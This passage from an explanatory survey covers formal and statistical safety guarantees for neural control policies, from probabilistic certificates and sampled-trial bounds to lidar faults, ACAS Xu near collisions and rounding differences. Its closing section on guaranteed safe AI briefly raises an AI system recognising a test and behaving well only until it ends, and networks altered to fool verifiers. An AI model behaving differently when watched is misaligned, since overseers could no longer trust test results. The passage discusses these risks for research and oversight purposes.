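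That rate becomes very large when the required success probability is high. If the initial and unsafe sets are one unit apart, a 99.9999% guarantee requires $V$ to rise from 1 to 1,000,000 within that unit, so the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. With both changes, they could consistently verify guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

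*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gets a better bound from the same certificate. If the system moves only a short distance per step, $V$ takes at least $N$ steps to climb from 1 to $\lambda$. If $V$ also shrinks on average by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, the chance of failure is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V$ rising by at most 0.5 per step, $N$ is 198, and the bound drops from 1% to less than 0.14%.

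They tested this on an agent that crosses a square floor of nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movement. A single policy for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the verifier could not certify it within four hours. They then trained separate policies for shorter legs between the rooms. Three certified legs, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, connect the start to the goal. Each guarantee covers every state in the small square where its leg begins, so it applies wherever in that square the previous leg ended. Multiplying the three probabilities therefore gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole journey.

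A 33% guarantee is too weak for practical use. The simulated trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for these three policies never touched a wall, so much of the gap between 33% and 100% is probably due to a loose bound rather than to actual failures.

Related work extends these certificates to continuous time, where *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains a bound of the same form. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of a certificate's guarantee still holds after the system changes.

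### Random events mixed with adversarial choices

Some uncertain events have no known probability distribution. An engineer may know how often a sensor fails but not how the driver ahead will behave, and treating the driver as random would require inventing a distribution. The usual solution is to let an imaginary adversary choose the outcomes that have no known distribution and to treat the rest as random.

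Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify neural policies in this setting over an unbounded time horizon. A policy is unsafe if, from some initial state and under some adversary, the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold $p_u$.

Their method groups states by their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "is $x + y$ at most 1?". It starts with one question, whether the state is unsafe, and computes the highest failure probability in the resulting coarse model. If this is at most $p_u$, the policy is safe. If not, the method collects paths to failure until their total probability exceeds $p_u$, then checks whether they can occur. A path may be impossible in the real system, or the policy may never choose the actions it requires. The paths may also begin at different initial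 states, in which case their probabilities can't be added. For example, if two initial states each lead to failure with probability 0.3 by different paths, those paths don't show that any initial state has a failure probability of 0.6. Whenever a check fails, the method adds questions that separate the states it wrongly grouped together, then tries again.

The tests used planning problems with whole-number state variables. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks drop onto a table at random, and the policy is unsafe if too many end up there. Given 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the method completed 16 of 32 cases. In six of them, it narrowed the worst-case failure probability to a small range, with all six ranges falling between 17% and 41%. Verifying one policy with two layers of 16 neurons took 18 seconds and gave a range of 37% to 41%, while verifying one with layers of 64 took about two hours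 and gave 17% to 19%. In the other ten completed cases, the method proved that the failure probability was at least 95%.

These policies are therefore far from safe, and the method's main achievement is to show this rigorously. Five general-purpose model checkers, which have no special treatment for neural networks, together completed only one of the 32 cases.

### What failure-free trials prove

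A guarantee based on sampled initial states requires only a way to run trials, such as a black-box simulator or a physical robot, whereas all the methods above need a model of the dynamics.

Suppose the failure rate is $q$ and an engineer runs $n$ independent trials, each from a freshly drawn start. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-q)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so a clean test rules out that value of $q$ with 95% confidence. The largest rate that it does not rule out satisfies

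$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is 1% for three hundred trials and one in a million for three million. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is about $6.9/n$. If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to find a rare bad start. If one start in 1,000 is bad, the chance of hitting at least one bad start in $n$ trials is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 95% at 2,995 trials. Adversarial search can find such a start much sooner, but a failed search does not bound the failure rate.

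When the dynamics are random, each trial samples both an initial state and the noise. A measured failure rate of 0.1% could then mean that one initial state in 1,000 always fails, or that every initial state fails in one run out of 1,000. Repeating trials from the same initial state would distinguish these cases, but only for the states that the engineer retests.

The rule also requires that nobody chose the policy because it passed the test. A policy with a failure rate of $3/n$ has a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 64%. The team can avoid this problem by choosing a policy before testing it on new initial states.

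Finally, a trial can only reveal failures that happen before it ends. Žikelić and colleagues point out that if the specification sets no deadline for reaching the goal, a finite trial can't show that a trajectory will never reach it, so statistical methods usually don't apply.

### Conformal and scenario methods

A conformal guarantee bounds a measured quantity, such as the return, instead of counting failures. Suppose an engineer records the returns from 999 random starts. If the next start comes from the same distribution, its return is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list. The chance that it falls below the 50th-lowest recorded return is therefore at most 50/1,000, or 5%. In the original running example, with no gusts, the 50th-lowest return would be about −1.16. The guarantee is that the return from a new start will be no lower than this with probability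 at least 95%, while the true worst case is −1.29.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require the new start to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing about how it was drawn sets it apart. The 95% is an average over possible test samples, so an unlucky sample may give a limit that fewer than 95% of new starts meet.

Scenario optimisation covers the case where an engineer fits something to the samples, such as the smallest tube that contains every simulated trajectory. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard result for convex problems. If the engineer fits $d$ numbers to $N$ random samples, with

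$$N \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, a new sample violates the fitted limits with probability at most $\epsilon$. For one number, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this gives about 158 samples. The formula is conservative. If the fitted number is simply the largest value in the sample, it leaves out more than 10% of new values only if all $N$ samples missed the top 10%. The chance of that is $0.9^N$, so 66 samples are enough.

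### From a global certificate to local ones

Smith and colleagues apply this to a simulation with 12 state variables, in which a drone must overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first. The drone uses a learned policy where a certificate supports it and a model-based planner elsewhere.

The method builds a coarse certificate in advance from 158 pairs of nearby initial states. It runs the policy from one state in each pair, replays the same actions from the other, and records the largest separation at every step. An initial state counts as certified if a simulated run from a nearby grid point still succeeds after its safety margins are reduced to allow for that separation.

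This region leaves out many safe states, so during flight the method also tries to certify a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary. It simulates the policy from 158 random states in the ball. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws a new batch. It accepts the ball once every run in a batch succeeds.

Smith and colleagues report a higher success rate over 500 random starts than any of the alternatives they tested, but the certificates are weak. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, up to 10% of states drawn from an accepted ball may still fail. That guarantee covers only the last batch, with the ball's size held fixed, and they leave the full shrink-and-retry procedure to future work. The coarse certificate also needs the separation limits for all steps to hold at the same time. For a 30-step run, the engineer fits 30 numbers, and the formula requires about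 740 samples instead of 158. Because the second start in each pair replays recorded actions, the certificate supports the claim that some sequence of actions succeeds from there, not that the policy itself does.

How the initial states are sampled affects which states get tested. In a 12-dimensional ball, only 1/4,096 of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre, so 158 uniform draws have about a 4% chance of including even one state from that region. A guarantee for a drone starting near the centre would then be based on runs from states much farther out.

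Computation was also slightly too slow for the task. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds, and each decision took 126 on average.

### Choosing a guarantee for a deployment

Suppose a cleaning robot is used in 100,000 homes, and each home's layout is part of the starting state. A sampled-start guarantee of 0.1% would allow the robot to fail every day in up to 100 homes, while a per-start guarantee of 0.1% would limit failures in every home to about one in 1,000 runs. An insurer who cares about the total number of failures could accept either guarantee, but a household would want the per-start one.

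Sampled-start guarantees suit systems whose starts come from a stable, well-understood process, such as parts arriving on a conveyor belt. They also suit systems with no model that a verifier can analyse. Per-start guarantees suit systems where the same start may recur or the distribution of starts is unknown, but they require a model that includes the probabilities of the random events.

A guarantee from sampled starts weakens when the distribution of starts shifts. If no set of starts becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, an upper bound of $p$ on the failure rate becomes $cp$, so an engineer who doesn't know $c$ has no guarantee after the shift. For example, the policy that fails between 0.999 and 1 has a failure rate of 0.05% when starts are uniform over $[-1, 1]$. If starts become uniform over $[0.99, 1]$, each state there is 200 times as likely as before, and the failure rate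 rises to 10%.

Such a shift can happen even if the environment stays the same because, as Marzari and colleagues note, a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. A guarantee for uniformly drawn states therefore doesn't carry over to the states a drone reaches halfway through a race. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold for the sampling distribution, not for the states encountered in flight.

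A sampled-start guarantee does not hold if an adversary picks the start. The adversary can choose $x = 0.9995$ every time, which raises the failure rate from 0.05% to 100%. A per-start guarantee still holds, provided the adversary stays inside the initial set and cannot influence or foresee the random events. If the adversary can also interfere during the run, the proof has to cover those choices, as Vinzent and colleagues' method does.

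The two approaches can also be combined when a policy is only partly certified. If the dynamics are deterministic and a verifier has proved safety for a region that contains 95% of starts, an engineer can run every trial in the remaining 5%. After 3,000 trials there without a failure, the failure rate in that part is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the overall rate is at most one in 20,000. Reaching the same limit with trials spread over the whole initial set would take 60,000 runs without a failure. If the distribution later shifts or an adversary picks the start, the proof for the verified region still holds, and only the sampled part loses its guarantee.

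## What a certificate establishes about safe behaviour

A proof that covers every initial state is still a proof about a mathematical model. Whether it applies to a physical car or aircraft depends on several assumptions that the verifier cannot check.

### The statement and its assumptions

A safety certificate that allows for errors proves the following. For every initial state $s_0$ in $S_0$, every sequence of reading errors $e_t$ in a set $E$ and every sequence of model errors $d_t$ in a set $D$, the trajectory

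$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, \pi(s_t + e_t)) + d_t$$

satisfies the specification $\varphi$ for $T$ steps. Many closed-loop proofs allow no error of either kind, so $E$ and $D$ contain only zero. The guarantee carries over to a real machine if six things are true:

1. The machine's next state never differs from the model's prediction by more than $D$ allows.
2. The policy's readings never differ from the true state by more than $E$ allows.
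3. The machine starts in $S_0$.
4. Nobody relies on the guarantee after step $T$.
5. The formula $\varphi$ describes what people want from the machine.
6. The verifier made no mistake, and the deployed software computes the same policy that the verifier analysed.

The theorem may be false if the verifier made a mistake. If any of the other assumptions fails, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees what people rely on it for.

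### Errors in the model

Certificates differ greatly in how much model error they can absorb. In the running example, suppose the motor's real strength is $b$ instead of 0.5, so the next state is $(1-b)x$. The state stays within $[-1, 1]$ for any $b$ from 0 to 2, so the policy remains safe even if the motor is four times as strong as the model assumes. The worst return is

$$-\frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1-b)^2},$$

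which drops below −1.3 as soon as the motor is about 1.3% weaker than the model assumes. The safety property has a wide margin and the return threshold has almost none.

The usual remedy is to prove the property for a range of models. If the proof covers every motor strength from 0.4 to 0.6, the guarantee tolerates a 20% error, but the guaranteed return falls from −1.29 to −1.48, a loss about 15% larger.

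In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied this approach to highway driving. They proved that a car in their formal model never collides, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and brake force vary. To get this result, they simplified the road to a single lane with other cars only ahead or behind.

An engineer can also check the model while the machine runs by comparing each new state with the model's prediction and switching to a backup controller if the gap exceeds $D$. The switch happens only after the model has failed, so the backup has to recover from a state that the original proof may not cover. A larger $D$ causes fewer switches but makes the property harder to prove. Some allowance for model error is necessary even in simulation, since changing the integration scheme alone ruined some of the pendulum controllers.

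### Sensor faults on a racing car

A proof that assumes exact sensor readings may not hold when the readings are wrong, even if its model of the dynamics is correct. In the running example, suppose a sensor always reads 0.1 too high. The next state is then $0.5x - 0.05$, and the state converges to −0.1. It never leaves $[-1, 1]$, so the safety property still holds. But a trajectory from $x = -1$ approaches −0.1 from below and never comes within 0.1 of zero, which the proof for exact readings guaranteed within four steps.

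Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on hardware. They used reinforcement learning to train networks that steer a small racing car along a hallway and around a right-angle turn. The networks' only input came from lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along a number of rays. The specification required that, from any start in a strip 20 cm wide, the car stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take the turn and drive about halfway down the next hallway.

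Ivanov and colleagues trained their controllers with two algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Their verifier, Verisig, proved seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 lidar rays safe in a model that assumed each ray returns the true distance to a wall. In the real hallway, shiny surfaces reflected some rays away, so those readings showed open space where there was a wall. The team ran each controller ten times with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed, and counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

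| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Not verified, DDPG (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Not verified, TD3 (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One verified controller was safe in nine of its ten runs with the surfaces covered and in none with them exposed. Across all controllers, with the surfaces covered, the verified ones were safe in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%. These counts only weakly support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model. Most of the unverified controllers had exceeded the time limit for verification, so they may have been safe in the model too. The training algorithm made a much bigger difference to safety than verification did.

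The difficulty of the proof was a better predictor of which controllers would fail with the surfaces exposed. Verisig verified the five TD3 controllers by cutting the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, but it needed 0.2 cm pieces for the two DDPG controllers it verified, which suggests that those two react more sharply to small changes in their input. They were also the only two of the seven that failed with the surfaces exposed. The predictor is rough, since two of the DDPG controllers that Verisig could not verify were safe in eight of ten exposed runs.

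Covering the surfaces is a simple remedy, but it works only in a prepared hallway, and even there some lidar faults remained and caused crashes. A more general remedy is to include the faults in the model. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. A proof that allowed any five of the 21 rays to fail would have to cover 20,349 combinations at every step. Verification already took one to two and a half hours on average for each piece of the starting strip, and only about a tenth of that time was spent on the network. Such a proof would also require a controller that copes with the faults, which Ivanov and colleagues were unable to train.

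### Bounded errors in a state estimate

Reading errors are easier to handle if they stay within known limits. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let an imaginary adversary choose the worst reading error at every moment. In the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that Gupta and Hwang solved, the term for the motion under the policy becomes

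$$\min_{e \in E} \; \nabla V \cdot f(s, \pi(s + e)).$$

For a simple controller, the minimum has an exact formula. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the actions the policy could take over all readings within $E$, and the calculation then uses the worst action in that range.

In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula determines the steering. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a set of test images and chose limits wide enough to cover a given share of those errors, but they didn't analyse the network itself.

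The proof succeeded for the planned starting state with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, the worst errors allowed could steer the aircraft off the runway. The proof applies only if every estimate during the run stays within the limits. If the controller used ten images a second and their errors were independent, all 200 estimates would stay within the limits only about 53% of the time. That is the chance that the certificate applies to the whole run. The aircraft's chance of staying on the runway is higher, because one bad estimate usually wouldn't steer it off.

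Lin and colleagues fixed this by trying many settings of the steering formula, which was practical because each calculation took at most two seconds. They found some settings that were safe at 99.7%.

In Lin and colleagues' other test, a rover drives in the dark, and the limit on its position error grows by 0.1 m every second until it turns on its headlights, which use energy. They computed how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. Bounding the neural controller's actions took about half an hour on a graphics processor, for a grid of 100 million points covering three state variables and time. For comparison, they ran 10,000 random trials from each state with the controller that the network had learned to imitate, but the trials missed many of the unsafe states.

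### Starts outside the proved range

The guarantee may not hold even slightly outside the initial set. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied the closed-loop behaviour of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which compress a large table of turn advice for drones. They checked whether a drone that follows the advice avoids a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of another aircraft horizontally while at the same altitude.

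The task was made as easy as possible for the networks. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every instruction exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart.

Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to a network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run the network on each one instead of analysing its weights. The verifier works backwards from every possible near collision, looking for a path that leads back to a valid start. It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, and near collisions still occurred. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path, and the networks turned it back into danger.

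Most of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof then succeeded for all intruder speeds and directions, taking 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. But the original range began at 100 feet per second, so the proof covers only 18% of it and applies only to drones flying at about 680 miles per hour or faster. They found another near collision at 964 feet per second, just below the restricted range.

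Random simulation alone would have underestimated the drone speeds at which near collisions can occur. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, the fastest drone involved in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, simulation found about one near collision in every 20 million encounters, none with a drone faster than 343 feet per second.

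The successful proof applies to the networks with rounding, not to the original networks. An engineer can make the proof apply to the drone by installing the rounding step on it, but this usually makes the control slightly worse.

### After the horizon ends

The racing car's certificate covers seven seconds. If the car were 0.3 m from a wall at the end of that time and heading straight for it at its top speed of 2.4 m/s, it would crash an eighth of a second later without violating the certificate.

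Repeating the proof for each new hallway would extend the guarantee, but only if the car finishes each section inside the next proof's starting set. The original starting set does not work, because the car enters the second hallway faster than it started the first. The engineer needs another proof, in which the car starts at full speed and finishes the section back inside that proof's starting set. An invariant set or a barrier function removes the time limit, but these are harder to find, and Prebet and colleagues obtained theirs for a single lane.

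### A correct proof of the wrong property

Before Bak and Tran's work, researchers had mostly checked the ACAS Xu networks one decision at a time. One property they checked requires the networks to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this property doesn't rule out the near collisions that Bak and Tran found.

A common measure for these systems has a similar flaw. It compares the number of near collisions in a large set of simulations with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions can do well on this measure even if it causes a few, such as the one where the drone turned back into the intruder's path.

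A return threshold can fail in the same way if the reward is badly chosen. The racing car's training reward was 10 for every step without a crash and −100 for a crash, minus a penalty for steering outside the turns. At ten steps a second, a safe seven-second run earns at most 700, and one that crashes on the last step can earn 590. Even if a verifier correctly proved that the return is at least 500 from every start, the car could still hit a wall at any time in the last second.

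A threshold above 590 would rule out crashes, but some safe cars would fail it because the penalty at the maximum steering angle of 15 degrees is 11.25 per step, which is more than the reward for surviving. The reward was a reasonable choice for training, since it produced smooth steering that is easier to verify. It would be a poor specification, however, and Ivanov and colleagues verified the distance to the walls instead.

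Errors can also arise when a written requirement is translated into a formal one. Prebet and colleagues worked on a case study that supplied both a specification and a driving simulator for training the network, but the two were inconsistent. They tried to repair the inconsistencies and found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

No verifier can check whether a specification captures what people want, because that would require a second, correct specification to compare it with. Engineers can collect trajectories that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable and test whether the specification classifies them the same way. They can also prove separate properties for safety and for return. Both take expert time, and neither guarantees that the requirements are complete. For example, a proof that the car stays 0.3 m from the walls does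 not show that it will avoid a person standing in the hallway.

### Differences in the deployed software

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the terms. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

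*No Soundness in the Real World* exploits these differences to mislead verifiers. Its test cases were image classifiers deliberately altered to behave differently on different computers. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Each of the ten verifier configurations tested missed at least two of the alterations.

Rounding error is much less of a risk for an ordinary controller. In the running example, the policy stays safe even if a disturbance pushes the state by up to 0.5 at every step, so a rounding error of one part in ten million makes no difference. The risk is greater if the safety margin is very thin, or if the network comes from a supplier who might want to deceive the verifier.

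The remedy is to fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of operations on the deployed computer, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network, but a new chip or software library can change the order, so the engineer has to repeat the proof after such updates. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover the worst order, which the paper conjectures is NP-hard to find. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, may be simpler for small controllers.

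The verifier can also contain bugs, as the wrong answers in VNN-COMP show. Some tools can write out their proof so that a small, separate program can check it. That leaves much less code to trust, though the proofs can be large and producing them takes extra time.

### The size of certified policies

Closed-loop proofs have become faster and cover harder dynamics, but the networks in the following examples have hardly grown. In 2019, Verisig could verify a racing-car controller with two layers of 128 neurons and 21 lidar rays, or two layers of 64 neurons and 41 rays. It failed at 61 rays, and a full scan has 1,081. In 2025, Lin and colleagues compared verifiers on a controller that also had two layers of 128 neurons, with three inputs and about 17,000 parameters. The controllers in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition had at most a thousand neurons.

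Methods that only run the network, like Bak and Tran's, work on networks of any size, but only when the number of possible inputs is small. Rounding each of 21 lidar readings to one of ten values would still leave $10^{21}$ combinations.

None of these policies is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or sending messages. The methods would be hard to extend to one. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows $10^{5000}$ inputs of 1,000 fragments, far too many to enumerate. Nobody has a usable $F$ for the agent's environment either, since it includes websites, other programs and people.

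The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a project on the formal certification of AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the project as active but reports no results.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more capable systems, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. These play the same roles as $F$, $\varphi$ and the verifier in a closed-loop certificate.

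Proponents of formal verification argue that testing is inadequate against an intelligent adversary, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. A proof that covers every input would rule out both problems, however capable the attacker or the system.

Sceptics reply that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. One proposed application is a DNA-synthesis machine with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. The proof would need a model of what each DNA sequence does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The initial conditions would also be hard to capture. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the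 brain, took up 1.4 petabytes. Sceptics also doubt that an outsider could confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

Proponents answer that engineers can design systems to be verifiable rather than verify whatever already exists. Engineers build bridges with simple models and wide margins, without simulating every atom. The running example supports them to some extent, since its safety property still holds when the motor is four times too strong. But margins only help with effects that the model includes. The racing car's model left out reflections, and it was fairly accurate only as long as no rays were reflected. The sceptics' case is strongest for environments with many effects that the model leaves out, particularly if an adversary can look for them.

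People also disagree about the specification. Few think anyone can write a formula for "does nothing catastrophic". One proposal is to have a trusted overseer, either a person or a slower AI system, judge whether an action would be catastrophic, and to verify the fast system against a model of that overseer. Critics object that verification needs a huge number of judgements. Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones had 3.7 million cases. If each needed one minute of a person's attention, the proof would take seven years of continuous work. A learned model of the overseer would be faster, but someone would then have to establish that the model is right. Defenders respond that a well-trained system may avoid catastrophe by a wide margin, and that properties satisfied this easily could be much easier to verify than good performance.

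The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical physical systems, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme later cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

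In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, current director Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs of correctness. Controlling physical systems such as energy grids remains a later goal.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. Even so, the sceptics' main objection is weakest in the new focus area. A program runs on a processor whose instructions are precisely defined, so a model of the program can be nearly exact. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

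Better AI helps most with finding proofs and less with settling whether their assumptions are right. Ammann expects trust in a proof to depend mainly on its specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. The sceptics also raised the problem of showing that a proof applies to the system in question, which Ammann lists as unsolved.

Proving properties of an agent's output also avoids the need to certify the agent. Dalrymple's example was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. If the specification is right and the proof checker is sound, the AI that wrote the firewall need not be trustworthy, because the checker would reject a firewall that violates the specification. This protection covers only what the agent submits for checking, not anything else it does while working.
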